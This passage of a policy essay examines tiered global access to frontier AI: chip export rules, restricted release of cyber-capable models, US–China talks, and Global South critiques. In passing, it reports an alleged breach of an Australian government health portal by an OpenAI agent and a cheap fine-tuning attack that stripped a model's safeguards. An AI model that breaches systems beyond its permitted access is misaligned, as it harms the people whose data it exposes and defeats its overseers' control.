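Critics also predicted that the United States would lose customers because of the rule. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. Microsoft had an interest in saying this, since the rule limited where the company could build. A week after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, and Murphy and Hązła thought the timing was perfect for China.

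Nobody can check the prediction, because the rule was never enforced. A quick switch to Chinese chips was unlikely. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Switching to Chinese open models would have been much easier, since a government can download one without anyone's permission, though it still needs chips to run it.

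Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the tiers but change them. They proposed a top tier that included the whole EU, Switzerland, Iceland and Israel, a higher cap for India, and no 7% limit on verified users. But they also wanted to cut licence-free orders from 1,700 chips to about 300, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and order the maximum through each. They noted that the rule let a government bargain for a higher cap but never mentioned that a country might move into the top tier. They argued that stating this possibility openly would weaken the impression that the policy aimed to shut out the Global South permanently.

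These changes would have addressed most of the complaints from Europe, India and Israel. Kenya would have gained less, because it would have stayed in the middle tier with a tighter limit on small orders. It could have moved up a tier, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advised Washington to keep the conditions vague to preserve its bargaining power.

### From repeal to the rule of November 2026

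On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. One of its reasons was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) adds that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

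The backlash abroad was probably only one cause of the rule's withdrawal. Chip companies had lobbied hard against the caps, and the new administration preferred to strike its own deals. President Trump was in the Persian Gulf that week, announcing large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *US export controls on AI diffusion officially paused* warned exporters not to assume that stricter measures had been ruled out.

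Stricter measures came eighteen months later, in a new BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repealed most of the old rule, including the country caps and the controls on model weights. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says that exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that it has a mechanism for adding more. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also set new licence terms for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies Washington has approved in advance.

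The other main control depends on a data centre's customers rather than its location. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts.

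At the end of 2026, the United States still sorts countries, but most of those that the Diffusion Rule would have capped, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, can again buy chips without a country licence. Israel is again outside a favoured list. Holland & Knight report that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new checks on chip factories, and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

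Nationality also matters in the five newly listed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers with an American parent company need no licence there if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud provider in Singapore can therefore buy chips without the approval that a Singaporean competitor needs. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that the rule would affect anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects. Companies that rent from American providers would be less affected.

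IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that on 17 November China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the new controls economic coercion. Shares in two Malaysian companies exposed to the data centre boom fell by nearly 20% that day. The governments of Singapore and Malaysia responded much more mildly than Poland's had. In *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), a Singapore government spokesperson said the country did not condone companies using their links with it to get round other countries' laws. The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials carry out checks. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply.

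### Reasons and consultation

In 2025, BIS stated only general criteria for the top tier. Gibson Dunn quote its explanation that these governments had "implemented measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies" and say that they were also supposed to have technology sectors that would use AI to advance interests they shared with the United States. BIS did not publish how each country measured up, so a government left out of the top tier could not tell what it needed to correct. Germany was in the top tier and Poland was not, although both apply the same EU regulation on exports of sensitive technology, which each enforces separately. Washington may have had evidence that Polish enforcement was weaker, but Poland's digital ministry said it could find no substantive reason for the decision.

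The ministry also said that nobody had consulted it at any stage. The White House claimed ten months of discussions with Congress, industry and "foreign allies and partners". Both statements may be true if American officials consulted only some allies, in which case the consultation itself treated countries as belonging to different tiers. BIS invited public comments until 15 May, but the rule and its country tiers were legally in effect from the day it was released.

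In 2026 BIS explained its choice of countries more specifically, citing a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted. Singapore could respond to this concern with figures. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Wong acknowledged that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 but used only 1% of the chips. Wong said his government knew exactly how data centres in Singapore used theirs. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Kessler on 17 November, and they agreed to work out how Singapore's users could keep their access. Poland could not start a similar discussion in January 2025 because it did not know what doubts Washington had about it.

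Singapore may have had other reasons to respond politely. Its police had been investigating a local company, Megaspeed, over suspect server purchases since early 2025, and both Singapore and Malaysia have built large industries on American chips. Their mild responses are therefore only weak evidence that countries accept a lower tier more readily when they are given a reason for it. BIS also does not seem to have consulted them much, since Singapore was still asking for details after the announcement.

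The drafters of a treaty on frontier AI could easily avoid the clearest mistakes of 2025. They could publish the test for each tier, show every government its own result, and hear objections before the tiers took effect. With that process, Poland would have known what to fix, or could have shown that Washington was wrong. Sankowski would still have been dissatisfied, because he objected to a limit on what his country could build.

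## Are tiers forming now without a treaty?

In 2025 American officials tried to ration chips. In 2026 access to some of the most capable models also began to depend on who the customer was and, for eighteen days in June, on the customer's nationality. Two American companies and the US Commerce Department set these terms without asking any other state to agree.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

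On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it first to eleven named partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

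In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Business Today (2026) lists India among the countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were included. Some foreign institutions joined the upper tier within two months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, so a government could not easily find out which others had joined.

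Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners whose software, if successfully attacked, could cause a catastrophe. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This measure favours very large countries and suppliers whose software is used everywhere. Only about sixteen countries have at least 100 million people, so the operator of Kenya's or Portugal's power grid would fall short however much its citizens depended on it. Anthropic did not make the figure a strict requirement, and it said it intended to reach many more countries. About 200 organisations had such tools, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need them.

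### Eighteen days of sorting by nationality

By June Anthropic also had two newer models: Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Fable 5, a public model with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone.

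The order gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had seen found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process was fair, transparent and set out in statute. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who was right about the danger.

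American organisations got access back first. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 of them, all operating or defending critical infrastructure, could use Mythos 5 again a few days before the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reported Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Access for customers in Canada or India thus depended on terms that the US government had agreed with Anthropic.

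*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order an escalation in the use of export controls. The Diffusion Rule had covered chips and model weights, while this order stopped foreigners from using a model that ran on American computers.

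For those eighteen days the exclusion was government policy, not just a company's choice of customers, and it used the bluntest criterion available.

### Published criteria, and a top level that Washington helps to review

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, available to applicants since 6 October, sets out three levels of access and the requirements applicants must meet. The lowest level is open to individual researchers and volunteers who maintain free software, and Anthropic aims to decide on their applications within two days. The middle level is for teams that test systems by attacking them. A government team can apply if it confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and it can show professional certificates, published work or a redacted report. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

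The top level covers tests on the most sensitive systems, such as power grids and the networks banks use to pay each other. Anthropic reviews every application for this level "in collaboration with the US government", and applicants must describe what they cannot do at the level below. If Brazil's central bank wanted to test its payment system at the top level, it would have to pass a review involving the US government and might have to reveal something about the system's weak points.

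OpenAI disclosed less about who got access first. On 1 September it concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI promised to release the model soon, but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and, later, approved members of a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson said the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations.

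Foreign governments can apply to Daybreak, though OpenAI warns that approval is not automatic. Some governments heard about such tools early. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI had briefed America's Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) on an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. A briefing gives a government time to prepare, even if it does not provide access.

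### The case for letting defenders go first

Both companies justify restricted release by timing. A tool that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. If the people responsible for the software get the tool a few months before anyone else, they can fix the flaws before attackers can find them. If everyone gets it on the same day, an attacker needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that the time left for defenders to get ahead is shrinking.

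The early results support the argument, although they come from Anthropic itself. Its first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Anthropic had already used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the volunteers who maintain it have fixed the flaw.

Excluded states share this benefit. A bank in Nairobi that runs Linux can install the repaired version even if it has never used Mythos. This makes staged release easier to defend than a cap on chips. An excluded country gets nothing from chips it cannot buy, but it may well be safer under staged release than if the company had released the hacking tool to everyone at once.

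But the benefit is mostly limited to shared software. Amazon and Microsoft have little reason to examine a tax system written for Kenya's government, so all its flaws will still be there when attackers get a comparable tool. Anthropic reports that the slow part of the work is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, not finding them. That is a fair reason not to give the tool to thousands more people who would all search the same programs, but a poor reason to keep it from Kenya's tax authority, which would be repairing its own code.

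Timing also doesn't explain why nationality should matter. A Japanese grid operator is as much a defender as an American one, so this argument justified restoring Mythos to Americans first only if foreign defenders were more likely to leak or misuse it. Anthropic also gave a different reason in April, when it wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Such a lead is meant to be preserved, unlike a head start for defenders, which is supposed to end. States outside the alliance could reasonably accept the head start and reject the lead.

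### What excluded states lack without a treaty

When states without nuclear weapons complain about the NPT, they can cite promises the nuclear powers made in it, but the states excluded from the top AI tier in 2026 have no such treaty. Anthropic promised to publish what it learned from Project Glasswing within 90 days, and OpenAI has offered some defenders subsidised access, but foreign governments cannot make either company follow through.

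The right to reapply is also weaker than an appeal, because the same company decides again. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. In April, it suggested that an independent body of company and government members might eventually take over this kind of security work. That body could hear appeals if its founders gave it the power to do so.

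Access can disappear quickly too. A party that leaves the NPT must give three months' notice, but Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable and Mythos on the day the order arrived. A ministry that had rebuilt its security work around either model would have had no time to find a substitute.

In one respect, though, excluded states are better off than the NPT's have-nots. They have promised nothing, so they remain free to train a rival model or use someone else's.

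### How long the exclusion lasts

The most likely substitute is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that such models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall, though the gap may differ for a particular skill such as hacking. Anthropic was more cautious about hacking, predicting in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

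On either figure, no single model stays exclusive for long, but the companies keep producing new ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores on a test of hacking skill. Claude Opus 5.5, which ordinary customers can use with safeguards, scored 67.6% when Anthropic ran it without them, overtaking the restricted Mythos 5.1 at 61.7%. By then Anthropic had Mythos 5.2, also restricted, which scored 76.3%. A country limited to older models may stay a few months behind for years, even though it eventually gets every model it was once refused. The delay matters more for security than for writing business software, because an attacker may need only a few months.

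Open weights also give attackers access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026), by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. A short lag between closed and open models therefore weakens both sides of the argument, because excluded states have less to complain about and defenders have less time to make repairs.

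Gomes wants the weights to keep circulating, with safeguards built into the chips that run them. He argues that restriction without a supervised alternative drives people to smuggled chips, offshore providers and tools that nobody monitors. His evidence, which includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, shows that people get around restrictions. To tell whether the restrictions made the world less safe overall, we would also need to know how many people they stopped.

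Many countries would also struggle to run what they download. Lehdonvirta and colleagues, cited by Gomes, found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres and that 30 of those offer the processors AI uses. Smaller models run on ordinary servers but can do less. Many of the best-known open models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen family, come from China, so a state that uses them to get around an American restriction depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish models.

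### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have also begun to discuss AI's dangers. When Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warnings about incidents. The White House announced that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

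*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' texts. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". The texts otherwise barely differ, and in both the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage limits what anyone may build, and the Greek technology site InfoCom noted that the White House had not specified which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

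In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on an AI dialogue between the US and China had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to compare the best ways to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control. He was describing plans rather than the results of a meeting.

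So far this is not a two-tier regime, since it gives neither power a right that it denies to others. Other countries may even benefit if it keeps two nuclear powers from mistaking an accident for an attack. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification system without comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to warrant a warning to the other.

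Other countries have a stake in that threshold. According to VOA, Australia alleged that an OpenAI agent, a system that acts on its own, breached a government health data portal. A channel between the United States and China would not oblige either country to warn Australia. Australia could at least ask an ally, but many countries that use American or Chinese models have no such ally.

The talks on testing could matter more in the long run. If the two governments agreed on how companies should test a model before release, they would in practice set the standard for models used all over the world. The NPT's basic division was likewise fixed before the two superpowers showed other governments their joint draft. Chesterman objects to writers who discuss what "we" should do about AI, because the states and companies that hold the power may have little incentive to use it for a common purpose.

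The United States and China seem far from a joint draft on AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most their relationship allows. For now, other states have more reason to complain about warnings they may not receive than about any rules the two powers have made.

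## What do Global South and digital-colonialism critics object to?

Critics from the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) were writing about foreign control of technology before anyone proposed tiers for AI. They mostly blame companies, and the dependence they describe developed without a treaty.

### Two theories of digital colonialism

Kwet (2019), in *Digital colonialism*, uses South Africa as a case study to argue that American multinationals dominate the Global South by controlling the software, hardware and network connections that digital life depends on. A company that controls these layers can charge rent to everyone who builds on them and watch everyone who uses them. Kwet adds that intelligence agencies in rich countries work with the companies to spy on people in poorer ones. In a shorter article, *Viewpoint* (Kwet, 2019), he writes that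 Google and Facebook had taken over so much online advertising in South Africa that they threatened the survival of local media.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias write more about data than about infrastructure. In *Data colonialism*, Couldry and Mejias (2018) argue that companies first have to turn daily life into a stream of records, which they then take for profit, much as colonial powers took land and labour. They reject the common description of data as the new oil because data do not exist in nature. Couldry and Mejias (2022) think capitalism alone cannot explain this taking of data, because capitalism grew out of resources that European empires had seized.

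The two theories differ on who is harmed. Kwet describes an American empire that wrongs whole countries. Couldry and Mejias think companies extract data wherever people are online, so a commuter in Chicago is a victim as well as a farmer in Kenya, and their account includes China alongside North America and Europe. Kwet's theory fits a dispute between have and have-not states better, because Couldry and Mejias give less reason to draw the line between states.

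The comparison with colonialism is weak because colonisers took land by force from the people who lived on it, while a company that copies a farmer's crop records leaves the farmer with both the crops and the records. The company also usually got permission through its terms of service. Goel (2021), in *The global digital divide is reminiscent of colonialism*, answers that colonialism no longer needs armies, only a technology giant that has captured a market, a government that pushes for free trade in digital services, and an international organisation that puts companies first when it makes rules. Her version is the most useful for judging a treaty, because governments wrote the trade rules she objects to and could change them.

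### Data work, minerals and data centres

These critics now extend their objections to AI. E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) uses the phrase "AI colonialism" to describe an industry in which rich countries take the profits and poorer ones do the unpleasant work. People in Kenya, India and the Philippines label the data that models learn from, some for as little as $1.50 an hour and without stable contracts. Kenyan moderators spend hours looking at violent material for social media companies, often with little psychological support. The article adds that miners in the Democratic Republic of Congo, some of them children, dig more than 70% of the world's cobalt.

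The labour complaint is the more convincing of the two. A rich company could easily pay for psychological care, and offering $1.50 an hour doesn't excuse failing to provide it, even if the other jobs available are worse. The cobalt figure is weaker evidence about AI, because most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, and Congolese mines would be just as dangerous without chatbots.

Critics complain both that the South has too few data centres and that companies are building too many there. E-International Relations objects that new centres in South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil use scarce water and electricity. Imran Khalid, a columnist in South Africa's Mail & Guardian, suggests how both complaints can be true. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre supplies the power and water but gets little of the technical benefit unless it owns some of the processing capacity.

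### Who holds the compute

The World Bank has compiled some of the best recent figures, which are for June 2025. It warns that they are only indicative, because companies and governments keep much of this information secret.

| | Share of world population | Share of capacity in the top 500 supercomputers | Share of co-location data centre capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | about 50% | nearly 40% |
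| China | 17% | 2% (probably an underestimate) | 7% |
| Other low- and middle-income countries | 65% | 1% | 16% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 16% | 0% | 1% |

The row above Sub-Saharan Africa also includes most of that region. The last column covers only co-location centres, which rent space to many customers. It leaves out the giant sites that AI companies build for themselves, and counting those would probably widen the gap.

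Writers on this subject often repeat that only 32 countries host AI data centres, a number that appeared in a 2025 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. The Times relied on a census by Oxford researchers, which *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) describes. The researchers checked the customer websites of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies to see where anyone could rent AI chips at the end of 2024. The paper counts 33 countries, the figure quoted in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Of these, 24 had chips suited to training models, and nine had only chips for running them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one.

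The census covers companies with about 70% of the world market, but it misses smaller local providers, university machines and private clusters. It therefore counts Argentina as having no AI chips, although the computer scientist Nicolás Wolovick runs ageing ones in a converted room at the National University of Córdoba. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adds that the method shows whether a type of chip is available in a place, but not how many there are. More accurately, nine big companies rented out AI chips from just 33 countries.

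Khalid also repeats the claim that Africa and Latin America together control less than 3% of the world's computing capacity. He gives no source, and it cannot be the Oxford census, which did not measure quantities. The African part is plausible. *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) reports an estimate by analyst Guy Zibi that the continent's data centres have 500 to 600 megawatts of live capacity. The Latin American part is more doubtful. According to UNDP's *Data in the Clouds, Centers on the Ground*, Latin America and the Caribbean have 4.8% of the world's nearly 10,000 data centres. If the region's share of capacity is close to its share of data centres, 3% is too low for data centres in general, though it may be right for supercomputers or AI chips.

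Latin America's data center capacity is also growing quickly from this small base. It rose by 41.3% in the year to early 2026, according to a report by the property firm CBRE cited in W.Media's *Latin America is growing data center capacity faster than any other region*.

Kwet would ask who owns the new AI hubs. American companies ran 87 of the 132 hubs in the Oxford census, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The researchers concede that this partly reflects their choice of companies, since a survey of nine foreign firms could not have found a Brazilian-owned hub in Brazil. But most of the chips came from Nvidia, whichever company ran the hub.

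Distance also causes practical problems. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents computing power outside Africa. Its employees try to fit their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster. More legal rights would not help Qhala much. The World Bank blames the compute gap mainly on the price of chips, unreliable electricity, scarce capital and skills, and weak local demand.

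### From India's summit to Geneva

Poorer states also complain about who makes the rules. In 2024, the UN counted 118 states, most of them in the Global South, that were in none of the seven leading AI initiatives. They now have more forums where they can speak than they did then.

India hosted the first global AI summit in a developing country in February 2026. Shortly before it, Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Dhar, the head of an American foundation, wrote in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure* that they hoped it would produce common standards for sharing compute, partnerships for sharing data, and training for regulators. Their model was the network that connects 170 computing centres in 42 countries so that physicists can use data from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A summit cannot bind anyone to build such a network. When the BRICS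 group of emerging economies, which includes India, China, Brazil and South Africa, met in New Delhi in September, its leaders were still calling for wider access to AI resources, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*.

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with nearly 170 states attending. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first AI forum with a General Assembly mandate that is open to every state. The UN had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The speeches followed the same pattern. *Dialogue as Governance* found that access to AI was the only recurring theme on which governments might make commitments.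 The statements contained little about where states could discuss AI as a threat to peace.

Delegates also had a preliminary report from the UN's new scientific panel. According to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the panel, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. One member, Song Haitao of Shanghai, told the meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes him as saying that AI agents have widened the gap and that open-source models give poorer countries a way to meet their own needs.

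The panel could help with this, because a ministry that cannot test a model itself can at least read an assessment that no company or rival government wrote. The Dialogue gives states less. They can speak there, but the companies and governments that build frontier AI do not have to act on what they hear. In the same week, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power instead of "a performative seat at the table". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports her reply that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible". A proposed UN fund for AI did not yet exist, and *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) quotes Baerbock as saying it was too early to discuss figures.

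In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. It could give poorer states more practical help than the Dialogue, because China has models, engineers and equipment to share. But China would be the host and main supplier, and it holds separate talks with Washington on the dangers of AI. Other members might replace their existing dependence with dependence on China.

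### The words officials use

UN officials prefer the language of the nuclear debate. Secretary-General António Guterres told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that "we must prevent a world of AI 'haves' and 'have-nots'". The same year, Lacina Koné, who runs the African digital policy body Smart Africa, told the New York Times that the problem was "the sovereignty of our digital future" as well as hardware.

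South African ministers have come closest to the charge of "apartheid". *Kubayi Warns AI Trained on Foreign Data Risks "Digitised Racial Segregation" in South Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a July warning by the justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi. She feared that models trained largely on foreign data would carry racial bias into South Africa; she was not talking about a ranking of countries. *AI development must reflect African realities and languages* (SAnews, 2026) reports a related complaint by President Cyril Ramaphosa, who said in San Jose, California, on 18 November that a system which does not adequately understand languages such as isiZulu or Sesotho "will not serve all our people equally".

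These complaints are about how well the technology works for Africans. South African researchers could address some of them by collecting better data, as Ramaphosa proposed, without needing the right to train a frontier model.

### Does the thesis count against legal tiers?

The critics of digital colonialism mostly describe inequality that markets produced, so their evidence is not a direct argument against a treaty that reserves frontier training for a few states. Kenya could not train a frontier model today even if the law allowed it. Khalid himself calls building general language models from scratch "a losing proposition" for countries short of capital, and would spend the money on farming, water and health. A government that took his advice would lose little from a ban on frontier training, as long as it could still get good models for those purposes.

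I think the critics are strongest on that proviso. A two-tier treaty would probably promise the have-nots access to AI in return for not building the most powerful systems. But access through a foreign company's platform is the dependence Kwet describes, and it can end within a day, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June. So the thesis gives have-nots a good reason to distrust the usual compensation for accepting a lower tier, even if it gives them no separate reason to object to the tier itself.

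A legal tier would also stop countries in the lower tier from catching up through competition, which markets allow. China's share of the world's cloud computing exports rose from 1% in 2016 to 6% in 2021, according to the World Bank. If a treaty in 2016 had reserved that business for the countries already leading it, China's growth would have violated the treaty. This is a serious objection to permanent tiers, but anyone who believes in free competition could make it without a theory of colonialism.

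Couldry and Mejias come closer to an objection of their own in *Making data colonialism liveable*, which discusses the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Schmitt argued that European international law had treated land outside Europe as open for Europeans to take. On this account, law helped authorise colonial conquest, and an AI treaty might similarly turn a few companies' lead into a right. That is a fair warning about a treaty that leaves those companies free, but it has much less force against one that strictly limits what they may build.

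Kwet's remedy is to decentralise technology by "placing control directly into the hands of the people". But if some models could help users make biological weapons, no regime could give everyone control of them while keeping them from dangerous people. Kwet would therefore have to oppose a ban that applied equally to every country, as well as a two-tier treaty, unless he made an exception for the most dangerous systems.

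### Risk, rivalry and control at home

The governments that put capacity-building first are also exposed to AI's dangers. Ramaphosa told the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September that the companies building the most powerful systems were themselves warning that these systems could be used for cyberattacks, could help with biological weapons and may be hard for people to control. He proposed an international body to evaluate AI scientifically. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that South Africa also supports outside checks on AI companies. A country that cannot audit a model or quickly repair its own computer systems may suffer more from an accident than the country that built the model. Poorer states therefore have their own reasons to want limits on frontier AI, and just as good a reason to want a say in those limits, since they would bear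 some of the harm if the limits failed.

The phrase "Global South" also hides disagreements about what the limits should be. At the UN, more than 130 developing countries speak together as the Group of 77 and China. But China is one of the two leading AI powers and would be in the top tier under most proposals. India refused to join the NPT, which let China keep its nuclear weapons. It has made 38,000 AI chips available at subsidised rates, and in 2025 it complained that Washington had left it out of the top tier. Moving India into the top tier would not help Malawi. World Bank figures also show that grouping these countries together is misleading, since middle-income countries other than China and India have 48% of the world's people and 1% of its top supercomputing capacity. Koné seems to expect little from solidarity: "Africa will strike a deal with whoever can give access to GPUs."

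Greater national control would not necessarily help citizens. Khalid wants governments to require companies to store local data at home. That might protect people from foreign companies and spies, but it also gives their own police easy access to their records. EJIL: Talk! notes that the statement of the Group of 77 and China in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The omission is weak evidence of bad intentions, because Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, while Uruguay, which belongs to the group, asked for AI grounded in human rights law. Still, the group speaks for most of the world's have-nots, and it asked for access to AI without saying what governments should be forbidden to do with it.

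Full independence in AI may not be available. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell "sovereign" AI packages that give a government more control over data and computing. The research institute Stanford HAI finds that these packages often rearrange a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country spreads its needs among several suppliers and makes sure it can switch between them. The Georgetown University research centre CSET adds that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it.

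A patient whose clinic could use a foreign model this year may well accept a lower tier, while her government holds out for a national model. Conversely, a government might accept a lower tier in exchange for systems that help it watch its critics, and international law would treat its signature as the whole country's consent.

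## Can preventing a catastrophe justify unequal rights to develop frontier AI?

A government might accept a lower tier because it thinks its own people will be safer that way. The usual argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Developing frontier AI risks mass harm to everyone, including people in countries that take no part in it.
2. The risk grows with the number of developers.
3. Nobody can make the leading developers stop.
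4. The least bad option is therefore to license a small group and bar everyone else.

Ford (2011), who had worked on nonproliferation for the US government, made a bold version of this argument about nuclear weapons in *Haves and Have-Nots*. People without earlier weapons, such as the Byzantines' Greek fire, surely wanted them, but he knew of none who complained that the monopoly was unfair. Nuclear weapons were the first that could destroy humanity, and he concluded that with so much at stake "non-catastrophe entirely trumps accusations of 'unfairness.'" He also thought critics were inconsistent to call the weapons useless yet resent not having them.

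Ford is surely right that letting more countries have nuclear weapons just to be fair would be no improvement. But his argument excuses inequality only if it is needed to prevent the catastrophe. For AI, the second and third premises have to establish that need.

### A danger to everyone

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of three main dangers. Terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, a state could gain a decisive military lead, and developers could lose control of a system. An engineered virus would also threaten people outside the country whose company trained the model.

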